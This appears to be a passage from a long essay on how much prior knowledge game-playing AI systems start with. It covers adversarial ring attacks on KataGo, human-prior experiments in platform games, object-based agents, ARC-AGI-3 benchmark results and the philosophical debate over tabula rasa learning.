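Other Go programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the games and learned to use the trick unaided. He beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in more than 90 per cent of games, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

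KataGo's search always applied the capture rule correctly, but its network had not learned to recognise early enough that a large ring was in danger. KataGo's developer suggested that convolution was the cause, because a network that judges groups from local patterns might fail on large rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this explanation by training a Go program with a transformer instead of a convolutional network. The program learned from self-play and won two of three games against professionals.

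They also tested two other defences. KataGo's developer had been starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from hand-built positions containing rings. The team itself trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. For each defence, they then trained a new adversary or adapted an existing one.

| Defence | KataGo's or its replacement's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
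|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-built ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against an adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer instead of convolution | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed, although the first two made attacks harder. KataGo learned to defend against the rings it had encountered, then lost to rings of another size or with different stones inside. People handle these variations easily. The transformer also lost, so convolution cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it, though they cannot exclude a more general weakness of deep learning. AlphaStar's league had included exploiters to expose such blind spots, and Wang and colleagues suggest that training against a population of opponents like this might make a system more robust.

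Built-in features had mixed success against such gaps. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) points out that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders. KataGo receives ladders as an input, and Wang and colleagues credit its additions with protecting it from some previously known weaknesses. Its network also receives the liberties of nearly captured groups, but it still misjudged rings. Tseng and colleagues found another attack in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the move would repeat an earlier position. KataGo did not foresee the problem even though its network's input marks such moves as illegal, which shows that a network given a fact does not necessarily learn to use it.

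The network's design could still help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network with both convolutional and transformer layers evaluated ring-shaped groups better than a purely convolutional one.

### Strength, speed and generality

There is strong evidence that general structure, such as search, increases a system's final strength. Every program that played in the chess tournament both with and without search was stronger with it. The evidence for building in human strategic knowledge varies by game. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master without such knowledge, whereas AlphaStar's agents trained without human games were still very weak when their short training runs ended.

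Stockfish, the chess program with the most human knowledge in its history, is still the highest rated. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives it a rating of 3,652 in April 2026, compared with 3,444 for Leela, though Leela has beaten it in several tournaments. Since losing to AlphaZero, Stockfish has added a neural network, and according to Monroe and colleagues its developers use thousands of processor cores to test over 10,000 possible improvements a year. Programs differ in too many ways for their ratings to establish what human knowledge contributes, but the ratings do contradict the idea that it always holds a program back eventually.

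The clearest benefit of domain structure is faster learning. KataGo's Go-specific parts cut the computation it needed by a factor of about 2.6, and how much that matters depends on how fast computing improves. Brooks cited reports that the time for a single chip's computing power to double was lengthening from one year to twenty. Waiting for faster chips to provide the same saving would take about 1.4 years if power doubled every year, but about 27 years if it doubled every twenty. A large company can buy more chips instead of waiting, but somebody with one computer may be unable to do the project without the built-in knowledge.

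Marcus also predicted that convolution would speed up learning, and early results in Go supported him. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer that learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker when both used the same amount of computation during play. But KataGo's developers have since added support for transformers and now rate them as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. Early comparisons can therefore be misleading when one design is mature and the other is new.

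How general a system is depends on which variations its design and training allow for. Unlike the AlphaGo programs, a single KataGo network plays on several board sizes, from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, and under several versions of the rules. Wu achieved this by varying the board and the rules during training and by designing the global pooling to work at any size, so here extra structure made the program more flexible.

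That flexibility is limited to Go. Similarly, the Chessformer design improved both Leela's play and a separate network that predicts human moves, but Monroe and colleagues describe its geometric component as specialised to chess. AlphaZero used fewer facts about its games and needed much less redesign to move between three of them. Neither approach made the programs reliable in unfamiliar positions, since networks with and without Go-specific inputs lost to a ring of stones.

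## How much do people and pretrained models bring to a new game?

DQN played each Atari game for 38 days, while the professional tester who provided the human scores had practised for about two hours. People appear to learn far faster, but the tester already knew about walls, ladders and bouncing balls, and had played other video games. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps. People cannot unlearn what they know, so the team changed a game's appearance until that knowledge no longer applied.

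### Hiding what players know

The game resembles Montezuma's Revenge. The player uses the arrow keys to move a figure along platforms and up ladders, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Touching a pink slime, landing on spikes or falling off the lowest platform restarts the game. Dubey and colleagues recruited 120 people online for each version and asked them to finish quickly, without telling them the goal. Each person played only one version.

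Most versions differed only in appearance and kept the same layout, rules and shortest route:

- To hide **meaning**, the team replaced the key, door, spikes, slime and ladders with plain coloured blocks. In another version they reversed the meanings, so that the dangers looked like coins and ice cream, and the ladders looked like fire.
- To hide **objects**, they kept the plain blocks and covered the rest of each platform with decoy blocks in other colours.
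- To hide **affordances**, which are the actions that a thing makes possible, they filled the empty space with textures like those of the platforms and ladders. Players could no longer see where they could walk or climb.
- To hide **similarity**, they also gave every platform and ladder a different texture, so learning about one did not help with the next.

The team also made a version in which the ladders looked normal but climbing them required pressing left and right in turn.

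| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders work differently | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meaning hidden | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Affordances hidden | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meaning reversed | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Affordances and similarity hidden | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Meaning and objects hidden | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
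| All four hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 players did so when the meaning was hidden. When all four kinds of knowledge were useless, people moved almost at random and many gave up, so the team raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general knowledge about objects matters most, followed by the expectation that things that look alike behave alike. Their ranking is less secure than the table suggests, because the version that hid objects also hid meaning, and the version that hid similarity also hid affordances. Hiding objects as well as meaning took players 3.4 minutes longer than hiding meaning alone, and hiding similarity as well as affordances took them 2.9 minutes longer than hiding affordances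 alone. Hiding affordances alone added 2.9 minutes and hiding meaning alone added 2.5, so the four effects are about the same size. They add up to 11.7 minutes, but hiding everything at once added 18.2. Evidently, players who lose one kind of knowledge can partly make up for it with the others.

### The same test on a learning program

The main game was too large for the reinforcement learning agents of the time, so the team gave an agent a smaller one, in which a robot has to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 action inputs. Another forty played it with textures that hid what the objects were and what could be done with them, and took about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. The agent needed about 4 million inputs for either version, or roughly 22 hours of play at the human rate.

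This agent was designed for games with rare rewards. To encourage exploration, it received a "curiosity" bonus for reaching situations it could not yet predict. A standard method, A3C, did not come close to finishing the small game in 10 million steps, because the only reward came at the end.

Hiding similarity nearly doubled the amount of play the agent needed, while hiding meaning, objects or affordances made no significant difference. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which has an implicit assumption built in that things that look alike behave alike. By their own test, then, the agent started with a version of one of the four kinds of knowledge, supplied by its designers, although they describe reinforcement learning agents as starting *tabula rasa*. The averages cover only runs in which the agent succeeded, so they do not show how often it failed.

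Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another game, the team hid rewards in empty parts of the screen. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### How much of this knowledge is innate?

The experiment measured adults' prior knowledge, much of which is learned. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors or that the left arrow key moves a figure left. When the team reversed the arrow keys, the average time rose to about three minutes, much the same as when they turned the screen so that gravity pulled sideways. Players had learned from keyboards what the arrow keys do, but their expectation that things fall down the screen may go back to infancy.

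Some of the more general knowledge appears very early. In research that Dubey and colleagues review, infants expect an object to move as a connected whole at two months, and group things by similarity at three to five months. They recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months, and cannot tell a step they can walk down from a cliff until about 18 months. This order roughly matches the team's ranking of what matters in the game. But knowledge that appears early is not necessarily innate, since a two-month-old may have learned it from looking at objects.

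Abilities that appear before any relevant experience are better evidence of innateness. Marcus cites a study in which fetuses late in pregnancy distinguished upright faces from upside-down ones, and others in which newborns distinguished speech from closely matched artificial sounds. He also cites the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who finds it hard to see how anyone could acquire abstractions such as objects, sets and places by learning associations.

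Spelke's name for this early equipment is *core knowledge*. As *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) explains, she and Katherine Kinzler described four systems, for objects, actions, numbers and space, and considered a fifth for social life. In an email that Marcus quotes, Spelke gives at least six:

1. objects and their motions
2. agents, with their intentions and actions
3. social beings and how they engage with one another
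4. approximate number
5. geometry for finding the way
6. geometry for recognising objects

She does not expect many more, because an infant with too many systems would have trouble working out which one to use.

Marcus drew on Spelke's work and his own research into mental computation for the ten candidates he presented in the 2017 debate with LeCun. He gives no examples, but a platform game can illustrate each one.

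| Marcus's candidate | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Representations of objects | The key is separate from the platform it lies on |
| Structured, algebraic representations | "The slime chases the robot" differs from "the robot chases the slime" |
| Operations over variables | "If x is a spike, avoid x" works for any x |
| A distinction between types and tokens | Spikes in general differ from this particular spike |
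| Sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and enduring individuals | The slime that comes out from behind a wall is the one that went in |
| Affordances of objects | A ladder is for climbing |
| Spatiotemporal contiguity | The slime moves along a continuous path |
| Causality | Touching the slime is what ended the game |
| Translational invariance | A spike is a spike anywhere on the screen |
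| Cost-benefit analysis | A distant coin may not be worth the risk |

Marcus later thought his list should also have included time, and perhaps the ability to infer what others intend. Translational invariance, which came from its convolutional layers, was the only item on the list that DQN clearly had. AlphaStar received objects and their locations directly from its interface. Marcus left tree search off the list because he thinks people probably learn to look ahead in games by combining more basic abilities. In that respect, he considered the AlphaGo family's built-in machinery more specialised than anything in the human mind.

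### Agents that start with objects

Tsividis and colleagues (2021) built an agent called EMPA around such ideas. They call the approach *theory-based reinforcement learning* because the agent learns a theory of each game. The theory is a model written as a short program, which specifies the types of object in the game and what happens when two of them touch. MuZero also learns a model, but one made of numbers with no fixed meaning.

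EMPA's designers built in the vocabulary for writing these programs, including the ideas of objects, agents and goals. EMPA infers from play which program best fits the game, and plans by running it. If a pink block touches the player's figure and the game restarts, EMPA can raise the probability of the rule "pink blocks kill the player" and immediately apply it to every pink block. DQN would have to adjust its action values over many such deaths.

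In tests on 90 simple Atari-style games, EMPA learned new games within minutes of play, about as quickly as people. This is strong evidence that the right built-in concepts can make learning much faster, but the concepts suited the test well because the games were written in a language of object types and collision rules. Jaiswal and Srivastava (2024), in *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors*, argue that theory-based agents are of limited practical use because they rely on knowing in advance how objects can interact.

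Jaiswal and Srivastava built less into their agent. It sorts objects into five categories: itself, static objects, good moving objects, bad moving objects and its own bullets. To find itself on the screen, it looks for something that has a unique appearance, never disappears and moves consistently when the agent presses a key. It then learns by Q-learning, as DQN does, but from a short description of nearby objects instead of an image.

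They trained this agent and a DQN on a game modelled on Space Invaders, then tested both agents on altered versions without further training. Scores in the table are percentages of the maximum. Random play scored 27 per cent on the original game.

| Version | DQN | Object-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 | 100 |
| New colours and sizes | 31 | 100 |
| New pictures for the objects | 30 | 100 |
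| Enemies in partly random positions | 28 | 42 |

DQN's score fell almost to the level of random play after changes that a person would barely notice. However, the comparison favours the object-based agent, because its designers gave it a ready-made list of the objects on the screen and adapted its description of the situation to each game. New pictures could hardly affect the agent because they are not part of that description. When the enemies' positions changed, which are part of it, the agent's score also fell by more than half. The DQN had trained for about a million steps, a small fraction of what DeepMind used, and had mastered only half of the original game. A fully trained DQN might be just as fragile, but this experiment did not test one.

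### How much play does each learner need?

| Learner | Game | Play |
|---|---|---|
| People | Dubey's small platform game | Just under 1 minute |
| Curiosity-driven agent | The same game | About 22 hours at the human rate |
| EMPA | Each of 90 Atari-style games | Minutes |
| Professional tester | Each of 49 Atari games | About 2 hours |
| DQN | Each of 49 Atari games | 38 days |
| Agents in the Atari 100k benchmark | Each of 26 Atari games | About 2 hours |

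The rows are not all comparable, since finishing a short game is different from reaching a high score at Atari. DeepMind's human tester and the Atari 100k agents are easier to compare, because both had about two hours of play. After that much play, the agents beat people at some games and fall far behind at others.

None of these figures include what people learned before the experiment. A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience, more than a hundred times the 912 hours that DQN spent on each game. People can use that experience in every new game, whereas DQN started from scratch each time, and its 49 training runs add up to about five years of play. If the comparison covers a whole lifetime, people differ from DQN in how much of their experience they can reuse. The comparison doesn't show that people could learn a game from so little play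 without earlier experience.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning new games

Large language models and related systems also bring earlier experience to a new game, because their developers *pretrain* them on huge collections of text, and often images, most of which people produced. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests how quickly such models, and people, learn unfamiliar games. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the reasoning tests that grew out of Chollet's work on measuring intelligence.

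Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. The game changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions do not help. No instructions explain the controls, rules or goal. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers limited the knowledge that a player should need to four kinds:

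- **Objects:** things persist, move, collide and can hide one another.
- **Geometry and topology:** shapes have symmetries, and one thing can be inside another.
- **Basic physics:** things fall, bounce and keep moving.
- **Agents:** some things pursue goals.

They excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". In Dubey's terms, this hides much of the meaning, but players can still use objects and similarity.

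The foundation describes the benchmark as a test of "innate reasoning rather than acquired knowledge". But its report on the previous year's competition, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes the same core knowledge as acquired in childhood, typically before the age of four. Comparing players requires only that every adult has this knowledge, so success at the games is not evidence that it is innate.

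### How people did

The foundation tested 414 candidate games with 486 members of the public and kept 135. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. The statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

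This selection favours people. Most of the ten testers would probably have failed a game whose rules contradicted human expectations, and the designers would have revised or dropped it. The benchmark therefore compares people and machines on games that suit human prior knowledge.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If a typical successful person needs 10 actions to complete a level and a model needs 20, the model scores (10/20)² = 25 per cent for that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. A model that needs fewer actions than the person gets a little extra credit, up to a limit. Later levels count for more, so a model that completes only the first three of five levels, using as many actions as the person, scores (1 + 2 + 3) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 40 per cent for the game. A low score can therefore mean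 that a model solved some levels very inefficiently.

### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, with 0.5 per cent. A small convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning had won a preview competition in August 2025 with 12.58 per cent. It learned which actions changed the screen and tried those. The preview used only three hidden games, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

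Scores then rose very quickly, but they depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize reports results for two kinds. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The *provider adapter* uses the model developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condense long histories.

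| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November figures in the last column come from ARC Prize's results page, which lists one score per model but not the harness used. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter for its 100 per cent. The other two scores were presumably achieved with an adapter as well. The November scores on the standard harness come from two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its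 Head Gets Dumb*.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software for GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result. Memory certainly mattered, since Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, but never below 96.7 per cent with the adapter. But the adapter contains no information about the games. Similar features, retained reasoning and condensed histories, tripled the scores of the earlier GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but that model still scored far below Astra.

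Harnesses designed specifically for ARC-AGI-3 can contain people's ideas about how to solve the games. The foundation tested one such harness, which researchers had developed on three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game and left it at 0 on another. The official leaderboard excludes purpose-built harnesses for this reason.

### What the models brought with them

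In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels. It also invented a compact notation for each game, with notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record planned changes to particular moving parts. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past observations and use it to plan. They report 99 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Their method is close to EMPA's, but nobody had to write a special vocabulary of objects and collisions because the models had already learned programming languages from text.

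Their learning within a game also differs from DQN's. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tries a few actions at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files, without ever adjusting its network on the test games. Using an openly available language model on a single graphics card, without internet access, it scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard.

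These results count against the view that designers must build in something like Marcus's list. Pretrained models represent objects, rules and causes well enough to learn unfamiliar games efficiently, although their developers did not hand-code those concepts. The results also do not support learning from a blank slate, because the models had already learned from an enormous record of human knowledge, including descriptions of physical objects, computer code and discussions of video games. AlphaStar also gained prior knowledge from data, by imitating human games, but that knowledge covered only one game.

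The models may also have had more specific preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle from a previous ARC benchmark, used the benchmark's colour code even though the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation took this as a sign that the training data contained many ARC puzzles. Developers could also generate many games like the 25 public ones and train models on them. The foundation keeps the games used for official scores private and made them differ from the public ones, which reduces the benefit of such training but cannot rule it out.

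Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, looked for prior knowledge in what players said. They asked people to think aloud while playing the public games, collected 144 successful attempts by 64 people, and compared them with 119 successful attempts by language models in purpose-built harnesses. Although the designers had tried to avoid similarities with existing games, people drew analogies with something outside the game in 26 per cent of attempts, and models did so in 22 per cent. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, and one model compared a game to peg solitaire.

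People correctly identified 4 per cent of the rules before seeing them take effect, compared with 7 to 11 per cent for the models. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, but others suggest that both groups knew what to expect from a game. They differed more in how they explored. When looking for information, people tried things just to see what would happen, with no particular hypothesis, in 41 per cent of their actions, compared with 11 per cent for models. People described rules loosely in half of their attempts, and models in 14 per cent. One person said that an enemy followed the player's path but didn't work out its delay, while a model recorded the exact coordinates and timing of an enemy's patrol. Models' written notes make such precision easy to see, so the recordings may exaggerate the difference.

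Liu and colleagues recommend that future tests include rules that contradict familiar expectations. Dubey's version of the game with reversed meanings tested people in this way, and they took more than three times as long as in the original. Making the same change to ARC-AGI-3 games would help distinguish a model's ability to learn new rules from its ability to recognise familiar ones.

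## What can "learning without prior knowledge" mean?

DeepMind made its strongest statements about learning from scratch in the AlphaGo Zero paper of October 2017. It titled the paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, described the program in the abstract as "starting *tabula rasa*", and wrote in the conclusion that the program reached superhuman strength "given no knowledge of the domain beyond basic rules". These phrases make different claims, since the last one allows for knowledge of the rules, which a literal blank slate would exclude.

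The image of the blank slate comes from Aristotle. Buckner explains that Greek academies used wax-covered tablets for notes and melted the wax smooth to reuse them. A blanked tablet still had wax that could take a mark.

### Four claims of falling strength

Saying that a program learned without prior knowledge could mean any of the following. Each claim covers whatever people supplied, in code or in data, before the program itself began to play, so a program that meets one claim also meets those below it.

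1. People supplied nothing at all.
2. They supplied nothing specific to the domain.
3. They supplied no human strategic knowledge, meaning nothing about how to play well.
4. They supplied no records of human games.

| System | Nothing built in | Nothing specific to the domain | No human strategic knowledge | No human game records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | Nearly | Yes, apart from the life count | Yes |
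| AlphaGo | No | No | No | No |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MuZero | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaStar | No | No | No | No |

No system could meet the first claim, because a program with no learning mechanism learns nothing. The last two columns are almost the same for these six systems, but they can differ. DQN learned without human games, but ending a training episode at each lost life in effect gave it advice that dying is bad. KataGo also learned without human games, until its developer added hand-built positions to correct a weakness that people had found.

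DeepMind's phrase about "basic rules" is the second claim with one exception. Whether AlphaGo Zero met it depends on whether the board's symmetries, which DeepMind used in training, count as prior knowledge. They arguably do, even though they follow from the rules, because somebody had to notice them and write code to exploit them. The perfect strategy for Go also follows from the rules, and a program that received it would hardly be learning from scratch. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries, so the phrase describes AlphaZero better than it describes AlphaGo Zero, the program DeepMind wrote it about.

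Marcus objected that AlphaGo Zero "absolutely is *not* a *tabula rasa*". Most of his evidence counts only against the two strongest claims. Tree search and convolution are general machinery, so they refute the first claim. The rules and the shape of the board refute the second, but DeepMind had exempted the rules in its conclusion and listed both in its methods section. His point that the team knew a lot about Go could count against the third claim, but he does not identify any strategic advice that reached the program.

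Marcus was therefore refuting a stronger claim than the paper as a whole supports. But the paper's wording can easily be read as making that stronger claim, because a search algorithm is human knowledge in the ordinary sense, and "tabula rasa" suggests the first claim more than the third. He worried that someone who read only the abstract might think the programmers had needed no knowledge of Go.

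Marcus's complaint about the scope of the claim has held up better. DeepMind wrote that pure reinforcement learning was feasible "even in the most challenging of domains", and did not discuss where it might fail. Marcus replied that the results covered one family of games, in which two players with opposed interests take turns, both see the whole position, and nothing is random. He mentioned other kinds of game, such as Diplomacy, which requires players to form coalitions, and Civilization, which requires them to weigh investment against defence under uncertainty. Two years later, DeepMind's StarCraft agent relied on games played by humans and met none of the four claims.

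### Built-in machinery that works anywhere

Buckner thinks nobody should expect an empiricist to defend the first claim. He calls his own position *origin empiricism*, because it concerns where the mind's first ideas come from and leaves open what faculties process them. David Hume held that all simple ideas first arise as copies of sense impressions. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn accused Hume of cheating by also assuming an innate imagination. Buckner answers that Hume's principle never excluded one. He restates the principle for neural networks, saying that simple concepts first arise from "systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions". Convolution is one such transformation.

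Buckner argues that, by this standard, AlphaZero's tree search is acceptable if it works equally well in many other domains. He finds it "more suspect" to configure the convolutional layers specifically for Go. He adds, however, that a layer has to have some size, and that its size is not the kind of innate knowledge rationalists had in mind.

The history of the systems mostly supports Buckner. AlphaGo Zero's network design came from image recognition, AlphaZero used the same design for three games, and MuZero took nearly the same search to Atari. But the search is not fully general, since it could not have handled StarCraft. Buckner's reply to Marcus also addresses search and convolution but not the rules of the game. Those rules are plainly domain-specific, and AlphaZero's search applied them at every step. MuZero, which searched inside a learned model, is a better example of origin empiricism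 than the program Buckner was defending.

AlphaStar, more surprisingly, also counts as empiricist in Buckner's sense. Its network had attention and recurrent connections, both of which appear in a list of domain-general biases that Buckner reproduces from the computer scientists Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio. The 971,000 human games it learned from do not count against it either, because an origin empiricist has no objection to learning from other people. Learning without human games, as DeepMind claimed to have done, is therefore separate from being empiricist in Buckner's sense, and a system can do either without the other.

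This test depends on what counts as a domain, a difficult question to which Margolis and Laurence (2023) devote a paper, *Making sense of domain specificity*. Marcus rejects the test in *5 myths about learning and innateness* (2022), where he calls it a myth that nativists must believe in innate domain-specific knowledge. He counts anyone who thinks that "some nontrivial stuff is innate" as a nativist, and he guesses that people have a mixture of specific and general mechanisms. He accuses his opponents of winning by definition, by broadening "empiricism" to cover every process and narrowing "nativism" to mean a complete blueprint of the brain.

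That warning is fair, but his own definition has the opposite fault. He concludes that everyone who does not believe in magic is a nativist. If so, the term "nativist" cannot distinguish DQN from AlphaGo, or Marcus from LeCun. Buckner's test at least produces different results for different systems.

### Does every bias weaken the empiricist case?

Childers, Hvorecký and Majer (2021), in *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition*, draw the opposite conclusion from similar facts. They use "priors" for anything fixed in a network before it operates, including its depth and the pattern of its connections. They argue that the more priors a system needs, the less it deserves to be called empiricist. They criticize an earlier paper by Buckner, which accepted that networks may need "infinitely-strong, domain-general priors". No amount of data can overturn a prior of this kind. For instance, a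 convolutional layer cannot learn to use different detectors in different parts of the board. Childers and colleagues find it hard to see why a system with such priors would count as empiricist.

Childers and colleagues see a precedent in the philosopher W. V. Quine, who tried to explain language as conditioned behaviour. When Noam Chomsky criticised this, Quine appealed to innate standards of similarity, which they regard as a retreat from empiricism. King's *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate* (2024) calls their reading "extremely idiosyncratic". Quine had described the behaviourist as "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate apparatus", and Chomsky wrote that no rational person denies innate structure and that the dispute is about its character. King's position is stronger, since Quine and Chomsky, the main opponents, both rejected the definition that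 Childers and colleagues apply to them.

Counting priors also gives odd results for game-playing systems. Hessel and colleagues replaced DQN-style heuristics with learned components, which added machinery to their agent. A simple count would therefore rate the new agent as less empiricist, even though it had fewer built-in assumptions about Atari and did better on tasks of a different kind.

Childers and colleagues make a stronger argument about training data. A network that sorts photographs may seem to discover the categories by itself, even though people sorted its training pictures by hand. They object to researchers treating these pictures as raw data after human minds have processed them, not to the use of labels itself. The objection applies to AlphaGo and AlphaStar, which first learned to predict the choices of skilled players. It does not apply to AlphaGo Zero, whose training targets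 came from its own searches and games.

Childers and colleagues also discuss evidence that networks and people categorise things differently. In one experiment, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues took pictures of one kind of thing, such as animals, and added features of another kind, such as aeroplanes, that people could not detect. They labelled these pictures as aeroplanes and trained a network on them. The network could then recognise ordinary pictures of aeroplanes, so the added features must have helped it identify them. Childers and colleagues conclude that such networks cannot justify empiricism about the human mind. The experiment does show that a network's categories can differ from ours, but it is weaker evidence against empiricism, because the network learned those categories from its data, as an empiricist would expect.

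Childers and colleagues instead recommend a hybrid inspired by Immanuel Kant, who held that experience supplies the content of thought while a small set of innate categories limits its form. Kant listed twelve categories, including unity, necessity and negation. Childers and colleagues leave the question of which ones a machine would need to future research.

### Possible, practical and proved

These arguments tend to merge two questions that Long keeps apart: whether building in domain-specific structure is the only possible way to reach human-level AI, and whether it is the most practical way.

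Long's answer to the first question is no. Arguments that such structure is necessary usually draw on linguistics, where Chomsky held that children hear too little speech to learn grammar without innate help. AI systems often have far more data than a child, so this argument does not show that they need the same help. On the second question, Long describes a trade-off between encoding structure directly and letting a system learn or evolve it, but thinks the past decade's results favour learning, for the reasons Sutton gave in *The Bitter Lesson*.

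Whether a program can learn without prior knowledge is a separate question from whether doing so is practical. AlphaGo Zero settled the first question for Go by showing that a program can master the game without human strategy. AlphaStar's weak results without human games came from short training runs, so they concern practicality. The computation KataGo saved by using Go-specific features also concerns practicality.

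Marcus offers a practical reason for building in even what a learner could discover for itself. A newborn ibex on a cliff would be better off with a few innate tendencies than with a flexible mind that has to learn from falls. The argument is good for animals and for robots that can break, but weaker for Go programs, because losing millions of games uses only computing resources.

In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild separates associationism from empiricism, two other ideas that have long been linked. Associationism holds that learning works by many small corrections in response to experience. Empiricism is a view about where knowledge comes from. Rothschild argues that modern AI gives real support to associationism. Systems for image recognition, language and game play all use gradient descent to bring a network's outputs closer to a target, and the hard part is often finding the target.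 AlphaGo's first network used the move a person had made as its target, DQN used its own later estimate, and AlphaGo Zero used the outcome of a search.

This success undermines an old argument for nativism. In Plato's *Meno*, an unschooled slave boy turns out to grasp geometry, and Plato infers that he must have had the knowledge already. Fodor revived the argument in 1975. As Rothschild summarises it, nativism must be true because no workable account of learning is possible. Such an account now exists, but Rothschild denies that empiricism follows. A general learning mechanism can operate on a mind that already has specialised biases, and this success does not change the evidence from infants for biases about number, agents and space.

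All six systems learn by gradient descent, from DQN, which was given no rules, to AlphaGo, which was given the outcome of every ladder. Knowing that a system learns this way therefore reveals very little about what else its designers put in.

Rothschild also mentions a proposal by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes and colleagues that evolution built specialised biases into the outer parts of the mind, such as perception, attention, motivation and motor control, while the central mechanisms of learning stayed general. AlphaStar has roughly this arrangement. Its lists of units and types of action are specific to StarCraft, but most of its learning methods are not. AlphaZero also had domain knowledge at the centre, because its search used the rules of the game to work out every continuation. MuZero moved most of that knowledge back to the outer parts of the system.

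### Is evolution a kind of learning?

Long also uses evolution to argue against nativism. Evolution produced whatever innate structure people have, and it did not start with concepts of objects or grammar. A general process can therefore produce a human mind without a designer who supplies that structure. If evolution counts as learning, even our innate structure was once learned.

Marcus calls the idea that evolution is just slow learning one of the weakest replies he has heard. If "learning" covers evolution, he argues, then it covers everything Locke, Plato and Chomsky proposed, and the word no longer distinguishes their views. One might as well say that rock formations learned their shape. In 2022 he added that someone had recently tried to persuade him that the structure of the hand was learned.

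The comparison with rocks goes too far, because natural selection, unlike erosion, does something like keeping the shapes that work and discarding the others. In this way it resembles learning from reward. Long notes, following Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, that natural selection uses very coarse evidence. It depends on how a creature's whole life turned out, not on the particular situations the creature met, whereas a learner like DQN corrects itself after individual moves.

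Marcus is still right about the individual, however. A foal that can stand soon after birth did not learn to stand, however its ancestors came to have that ability. Long can accept this, because his argument concerns how the structure arose, while Marcus is asking what a creature has at birth. The same distinction applies to agents trained with Disco103, DeepMind's discovered learning rule.

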